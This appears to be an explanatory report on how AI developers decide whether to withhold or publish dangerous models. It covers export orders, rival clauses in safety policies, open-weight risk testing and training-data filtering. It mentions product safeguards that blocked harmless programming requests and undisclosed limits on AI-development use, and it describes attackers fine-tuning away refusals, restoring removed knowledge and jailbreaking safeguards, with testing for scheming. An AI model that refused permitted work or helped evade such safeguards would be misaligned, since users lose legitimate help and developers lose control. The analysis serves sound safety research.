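On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

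The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the flaws were minor and already known. It also found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work without any workaround.

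Anthropic was now using the replication argument against a restriction, though more narrowly than its critics do. When it restored the model, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 gave attackers no unique abilities but that Mythos 5 did, so it kept Mythos 5 restricted. Both use the same underlying model, so the distinction depends on Fable's safeguards working. If someone found a universal jailbreak, the comparison with GPT-5.5 would no longer hold.

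In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this publicly. The Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

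Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic said a new safeguard blocked more harmless programming requests than the old one. It also said CAISI had examined both safeguards and found them extremely strong.

Anthropic had chosen partners by what they protect, wherever they were based, but the government chose by nationality. A foreign power company therefore lost a tool for finding flaws in its own systems, while an American one could get it back early. The order also applied to only one developer. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

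### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November Amodei announced several kinds of delay, which news reports sometimes treated as one. He wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

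Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, or possibly later, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, confirms that existing models stayed available, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were only three weeks old.

Amodei gave the state of Anthropic's own safeguards as the reason for the release pause. He discussed rivals mostly to explain how a delay could set Anthropic back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called a six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued, and he expected it to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

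Amodei also hoped that rivals would follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes others more careful. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This mechanism is more specific than the example OpenAI hoped to set in 2019, because it gives rivals a selfish reason to copy the practice. The evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection.

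By Amodei's account, the mechanism works best for the company in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks this is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even the best practices are still woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down further without losing all its influence.

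Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He also wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. He therefore treats rivals as a reason both to limit how long Anthropic waits alone and to seek rules that make everyone wait.

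### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI never withheld GPT-5.5 from the public the way Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. In April it already had a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, that gives vetted organisations access to models for security work. The source who spoke to Axios expected OpenAI to release its Mythos-like model only to a small set of companies through this programme. That model may have been GPT-5.5, which the public could use within weeks. By November OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for security work.

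Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with similar arrangements, with safeguards on the public model and special access for security specialists. They differed mainly in timing, as Anthropic went about nine weeks without a public version. GPT-5.5 was available for most of that time, so the extra protection from withholding Mythos Preview depended on how much more capable it was than GPT-5.5 and on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

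In October, Google DeepMind limited the first release of Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users. A company might do this because it fears misuse, wants to find faults before a wider launch, or has too few chips to serve everyone. The limited release is therefore weak evidence of how Google DeepMind takes rivals into account.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

All three companies have published policies on their precautions for dangerous models, and each has included a clause about other developers. OpenAI's is in the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

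| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | Stop delaying a dangerous model | It continues to publish risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It confirms that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards for that kind of risk | It judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival |
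| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Not adopt some of its own | None specified |

Only OpenAI's clause requires the rival to have released something. It also has the strictest conditions, although OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition about overall risk. Google DeepMind reasons that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Secure storage of weights is a plausible example, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal another's.

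Anthropic's clause replaced a stronger promise. Until February 2026, the company had committed to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds if it lacked adequate safeguards. That policy also said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The new version made the company's competitive position the general test. Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead", a phrase that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* attributes to Axios.

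Anthropic's explanation, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

The test depends on how far ahead of its rivals a developer is, which developers judge badly, as Anthropic's April forecast showed. A company that overestimates its lead will keep restricting access after the clause would have allowed it to stop, and so lose money, while one that underestimates it may release a dangerous model when it could still have waited. Commercial pressure makes it more tempting to underestimate the lead, and outsiders cannot easily check what a company believes about its rivals' unreleased models.

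So far, Anthropic has been more cautious than its clause requires. It continued to restrict the Mythos models after GPT-5.5 appeared, and it paused general releases in November even though Amodei thought American rivals were only a few months behind or ahead. But voluntary restraint is harder for critics to enforce. Greenblatt prefers to press companies to keep their commitments, which is less effective once a company has replaced a firm commitment with a conditional one.

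### Following the least careful developer

Critics can object that such clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and their safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 50% of attempts at misuse. If the third company's release allows the other two to weaken their safeguards, they could stop just over 50% of attempts and still be more protective than the third. Nearly half of all attempts to misuse the first company's model would then succeed, up from 5%.

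How much harm this adds depends on whether attackers would otherwise have used the third company's model. If they could all switch easily, the first company's stricter safeguards were already preventing little harm. But some attackers may not know which model is the least protected, or may already have lost their accounts with the third company. In such cases, OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out the change if OpenAI applied it honestly. A series of small relaxations could still add up, as with the moving baseline.

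The usual objection to restricting access is that one company's restraint protects nobody if a rival offers the same thing. Companies may also refuse commitments that could leave them permanently behind, so a conditional promise may be the strongest one they will make. Anthropic also argues that careful developers who stop will lose influence to careless ones.

This reply is a more convincing argument for training a model than for releasing it. A company that stops training falls behind, and its safety researchers may no longer have the most advanced models to study. A company that trains a model but restricts access to it gives up revenue but keeps the model. Anthropic could still study Mythos Preview and use it to build better models. Restricting access also offers some protection when a rival's model is weaker or better guarded. GPT-5.5 was public in May, but releasing Mythos Preview without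 safeguards would still have helped attackers whom OpenAI was blocking.

A law that binds every developer would remove most of the conflict. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause is needed. He preferred requiring companies to stop until they have the right safeguards, rather than limiting their computing power, because a company could then end the pause by making its technology safer. But American law would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equivalent model, so such a law protects best against rivals under the same government.

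### Marketing, revenue and scarce chips

Some people suspect that Anthropic restricts models for its own benefit and presents this as caution. GlobalCapital's *AI's rapidly developing threat demands urgent attention* acknowledged in April that the easy response to the Mythos announcement was cynicism. Cynics may suspect that the restriction was advertising, that it made money, or that Anthropic did not have enough chips to serve everyone.

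Anthropic's announcement worked as advertising, and Axios noted that Mythos was widely hyped. But AISI's tests confirmed the model's unusual hacking ability. An accurate warning can also be good publicity, so the attention Anthropic received is poor evidence of its motive.

Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the November delays, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise makes it harder to argue that the delays were a sacrifice, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic expected it. Investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

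Little evidence suggests that restricting Mythos Preview was the most profitable choice. After their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5. But there were only about 200 partners, while Fable 5 was, by Anthropic's count, available to hundreds of millions of people within days of its launch.

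Scarce computing power more plausibly explains part of the delay. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June, after which it planned to charge for each use until it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). If the company was short of capacity in June, it may well have been short in April, when it was offering a more expensive model.

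A shortage of chips cannot explain who received the later models, though. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same price and underlying model, yet Anthropic restricted one and sold the other to the public. They differed in their safeguards, as one would expect if misuse was the main concern. A shortage also does not explain why Anthropic limited the first partners to cybersecurity work, since it could have rationed the model by price.

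Anthropic also accepted some dissatisfaction among its customers, acknowledging that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad and that businesses disliked the 30-day storage of user data. Amodei claims that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed. In his view, Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes failed to do so, and sometimes had no real choice.

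Fable 5's limits on using the model for AI development give more reason to suspect self-interest than its restrictions on hacking do. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over these limits, which Anthropic had not disclosed to users. The company replied that they did not affect the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work, and then changed course. The limits could slow a dangerous acceleration in AI research, which Amodei has warned about, but they could also slow Anthropic's competitors. Customers who do not know that a limit exists cannot judge which purpose it serves.

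## How do developers that publish weights justify the release?

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it had to guess how soon rivals would match the model. Developers that publish weights usually have the easier task of comparing their model with ones that anyone can already download. Their usual reasoning has four steps.

1. Measure how much the model could help someone do serious harm.
2. Assume that users will remove its safeguards, and measure again without them.
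3. Compare the result with existing open-weight models.
4. Publish if the new model adds little.

This reasoning is stronger than the replication argument because it requires no forecast, but it covers fewer models because it cannot justify releasing the first open model of a given strength. A developer whose model is stronger than every open model has to show that it is not dangerous enough to matter, or remove the dangerous ability before publishing.

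### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so hardware costs would stop few attackers.

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the published version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become after an attacker altered it. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain the model but not build an equally good one from scratch. This attacker is in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", where a release makes the most difference.

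Whether an attacker can build a model from scratch, rather than only retrain a released one, depends more on skill than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours. At the roughly $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy paid, that would cost about $6 million, which the imagined attacker might be able to afford. The attacker would still need the data, the engineers and enough money for failed attempts.

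The researchers then trained the model further, as an attacker might, so that it refused almost no harmful requests but kept its general ability. They also trained versions specifically for biology and for hacking, and kept all of these versions private.

The researchers wanted to know whether an altered gpt-oss could reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To find out, they compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the threshold. To learn whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, they also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

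| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions about the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
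| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Five cyber ranges, without hints | Both solved none | Not compared |

The altered model was generally the best open model at biology, though usually by a small margin. Extra training in hacking hardly helped. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

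OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold even after this training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might slightly increase biological capability, but considered the marginal risk small. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study has two opposing biases. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated the altered gpt-oss, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. This second bias matters more for the High threshold, where OpenAI needed an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

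OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method: SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. One urgent recommendation OpenAI declined was to build a stronger system around the model in every test. OpenAI expected little further gain from this, but it might have produced higher scores.

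The hacking results for gpt-oss went out of date quickly. The model's main weaknesses were general, so later open models could overcome them just by getting better at long tasks. Less than a year after OpenAI published gpt-oss, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on AISI's cyber range.

### How rivals changed the answer

OpenAI's answer about biology depended partly on when it compared the models. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better. Partway through the testing, other developers published Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss.

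The added risk from releasing gpt-oss fell, although the model itself became no safer. A developer can therefore sometimes justify a release by waiting a few weeks for rivals to release their own models. This is reasonable for a single release but doesn't solve the moving-baseline problem, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI's approach for using a standard that shifts, relying on internal frameworks and lacking external oversight. The last criticism is only partly fair, since outsiders reviewed the method, although OpenAI still made the decision. Özcan and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's more careful procedure evidently did not become the norm straight away.

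OpenAI was right to assume that people would remove the safeguards. Hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts gpt-oss with a faulty update to GPT-4o, a closed model. OpenAI withdrew that update in 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way. People were downloading its larger version more than 3 million times a month.

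### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines used much the same reasoning in 2026 for the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

It considered more than capability. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still be easier to misuse, for example because it accepts images or is simple to customise. Wallace and colleagues had relied on test scores alone and listed this as a limitation. Images matter in biology because much laboratory work involves interpreting what one sees. gpt-oss accepts only text, whereas Inkling accepts text, images and audio.

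The company's own tests had three parts. The first covered weapons and hacking, including whether the models could apply relevant knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of harmful requests, and the third combined harmful and similar-looking harmless prompts in 17 languages. In all three, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the model's rules, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including children. FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. None found that the model would meaningfully increase real-world risk or, where relevant, that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. Only FAR.AI's tests directly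 address whether Inkling would help someone cause a catastrophe.

Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. This was a milder test than OpenAI's, which also included training in the dangerous subjects. The difference may not matter much, since Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their model's improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to better use of a web browser.

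Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was not likely to add material risk. The company reported the findings without scores, so readers must rely largely on its judgement and that of its testers. It also has an interest in the outcome because it sells a service for fine-tuning models.

The developer acknowledges that this reasoning will not hold indefinitely. It expects that the balance of risks will change as its models approach the frontier, and that its approach will have to change too. It has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving from a hosted service to open weights, or what would make it stop. These questions were easy to postpone for Inkling because comparable models were already public, but they will matter much more for a model with no open equivalent.

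### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta had tried to make a similar comparison a standing rule in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, which set danger thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. If a model reached the highest threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model.

Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* criticised the word "uniquely" for narrowing the thresholds and for being unclear. Under a strict reading, the rule would excuse a company whenever another company's model could provide the same help. Suppose a group could make a weapon with help from either Meta's model or a rival's, but not without one of them. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, so neither company would have to stop, even though the attack would be impossible if both did.

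Meta also required precautions before external release of a model that gave attackers significant help, even if that help was not unique, according to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post describes the commitment as very high-level and the precautions as unpromising.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document, keeps the "uniquely enable" test for only one of the two ways a model can reach the highest threshold. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. If it could, Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level. This test is better because two equivalent models can both contribute substantially to an attack.

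Meta also limits how far a rival's release can justify its own. Its framework covers outcomes that people could not achieve at the same scale or cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. A rival's open-weight model is general-purpose AI, so it should not count as one of those tools. However, Meta also compares each new model with similar ones, which could influence how serious it judges a risk to be.

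Meta's new test, if applied strictly, would make it very hard to publish the weights of a dangerous model, because Meta has to show that its safeguards work for the kind of release it plans, and people who download weights can remove many of them. A rule like this is useful only if outsiders can see whether the company follows it. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework. Meta now promises a report for each frontier model it releases, open or closed, and an update if it later publishes the weights of a closed one.

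### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer whose model would add too much risk can try to publish it without the dangerous ability. Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can recover it. If the developer removes documents containing that knowledge before training, the model may never acquire it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in biology. The researchers, mainly at EleutherAI and AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full collection of text and the others on filtered versions.

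The filter first searched each document for terms that often appear in writing about biological threats. The strictest version discarded any document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main collection. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers used harmless questions on subjects related to biological weapons to measure what the models had learned. The questions came from an existing multiple-choice test with four options, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers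 saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

Researchers tried to restore the filtered-out knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models trained on filtered data resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers apply after the main training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the earlier safeguards.

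The results have important limits. The filtered models could use the answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it, so a model with a search tool might regain much of the missing ability. A second safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences tested withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size and far smaller than the leading ones.

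O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 300 million tokens is not much. Someone who can retrain a model briefly can usually afford to continue. They think finding good training material may be the greater obstacle. The harmless research collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts, but nobody has established how much dangerous material an attacker would need. Such a cost would stop most individuals, but not a state or a rich criminal group.

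OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. It roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as expected from its general ability. The two findings are compatible, because a model may learn nearly as much from half of the documents on a subject as from all of them. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a strong model might work out some of the missing knowledge by general reasoning.

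### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is an example of data filtering in a model that scientists use. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained it on DNA sequences instead of text and published the weights in 2025. To reduce the risk of misuse, the developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. The model performed poorly on those viruses, as they intended.

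Outside researchers later found that further training on viral sequences could restore part of the missing ability. The protection was weaker than *Deep Ignorance* would suggest, probably because scientists routinely publish viral genomes, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to write new training material. Evo 2 had also learned a great deal about genomes in general, which may have made the missing part easier to learn. Casper and colleagues similarly find that filtering can build fairly durable safeguards when it removes an entire field of science, but not when it removes a narrower topic.

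Even so, the restored ability would be of little use to most novices, who would not know how to interpret a prediction about a DNA sequence or make a virus from it. Filtering protects least against trained biologists, who are best able to use Evo 2 for harm and most likely to be able to retrain it or find someone who can.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking in October 2026. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Moonshot wanted to reduce the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws but keep its general programming skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

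| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about one sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who switched from Kimi K3 to the new model would still have solved well over twice as many tasks.

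Without the removal, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's open model, but the published version scored lower. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of open models' hacking ability. It therefore followed the usual reasoning, except that it first weakened its model so that the comparison would support release.

This justification depends on a single test that Moonshot designed and ran itself. A model can be worse than a rival at exploiting individual flaws but better at other parts of an attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so it may have added considerable risk even if it was worse than DeepSeek's model at writing exploits.

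The removal probably had such a small effect partly because hacking draws heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot had deliberately kept. On one test of programming agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Maier also points out that the new model was built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differed mainly in its later training. If Kimi K3 had already been trained on material about cyberattacks, removing that material afterwards would not have erased what it had learned.

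Removing hacking ability also hinders defenders, who often need to show that a flaw is exploitable before they can separate it from the false alarms that already overwhelm maintainers. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

Moonshot may also have had political reasons. InternetUA reported that, a week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws automatically. The White House had also accused the company of using banned American chips. A model with reduced hacking ability was easier to defend to both governments, whether or not it hindered attackers.

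### Whom does this stop?

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is most useful against novices, but only until someone restores it for them. Restoring missing biological knowledge requires suitable data and some expertise, so copies with that knowledge restored should take longer to appear than copies altered only to stop refusing requests.

Novices could also give a filtered model the missing information themselves, or let it search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model then adds little, because a person could find the same information with a search tool. This is only partly convincing, since a model may also explain the information and help apply it. Still, a novice who does not know what to look for would be worse off with a filtered model than with an unfiltered one.

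A capable criminal group might find the extra data and training a serious nuisance, particularly if it had programmers but no biologists. A state could pay for the data and training, and might already employ scientists who know what the filter removed. Filtering therefore resembles withholding a model in that it delays less capable actors most, but it restricts legitimate users much less, since they can still download a model that does nearly everything else.

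For hacking, the evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that removal does not stop novices or determined actors. The published model could solve most of Moonshot's tasks without retraining, and AISI found that it refused none of the tasks it was given. An attacker who needed the last few percentage points of performance could also use DeepSeek's model.

A developer could measure how well filtering protects a model before relying on it. OpenAI's researchers had the money and skill to imitate a determined attacker, but they did not try training the model on the biology documents that had been filtered out. A developer that tried this, with help from specialists, would learn roughly how much time and money an attacker needs to restore the ability. If an attacker needed only a few days and a few thousand dollars, the developer would have to judge the release as though it had filtered nothing out.
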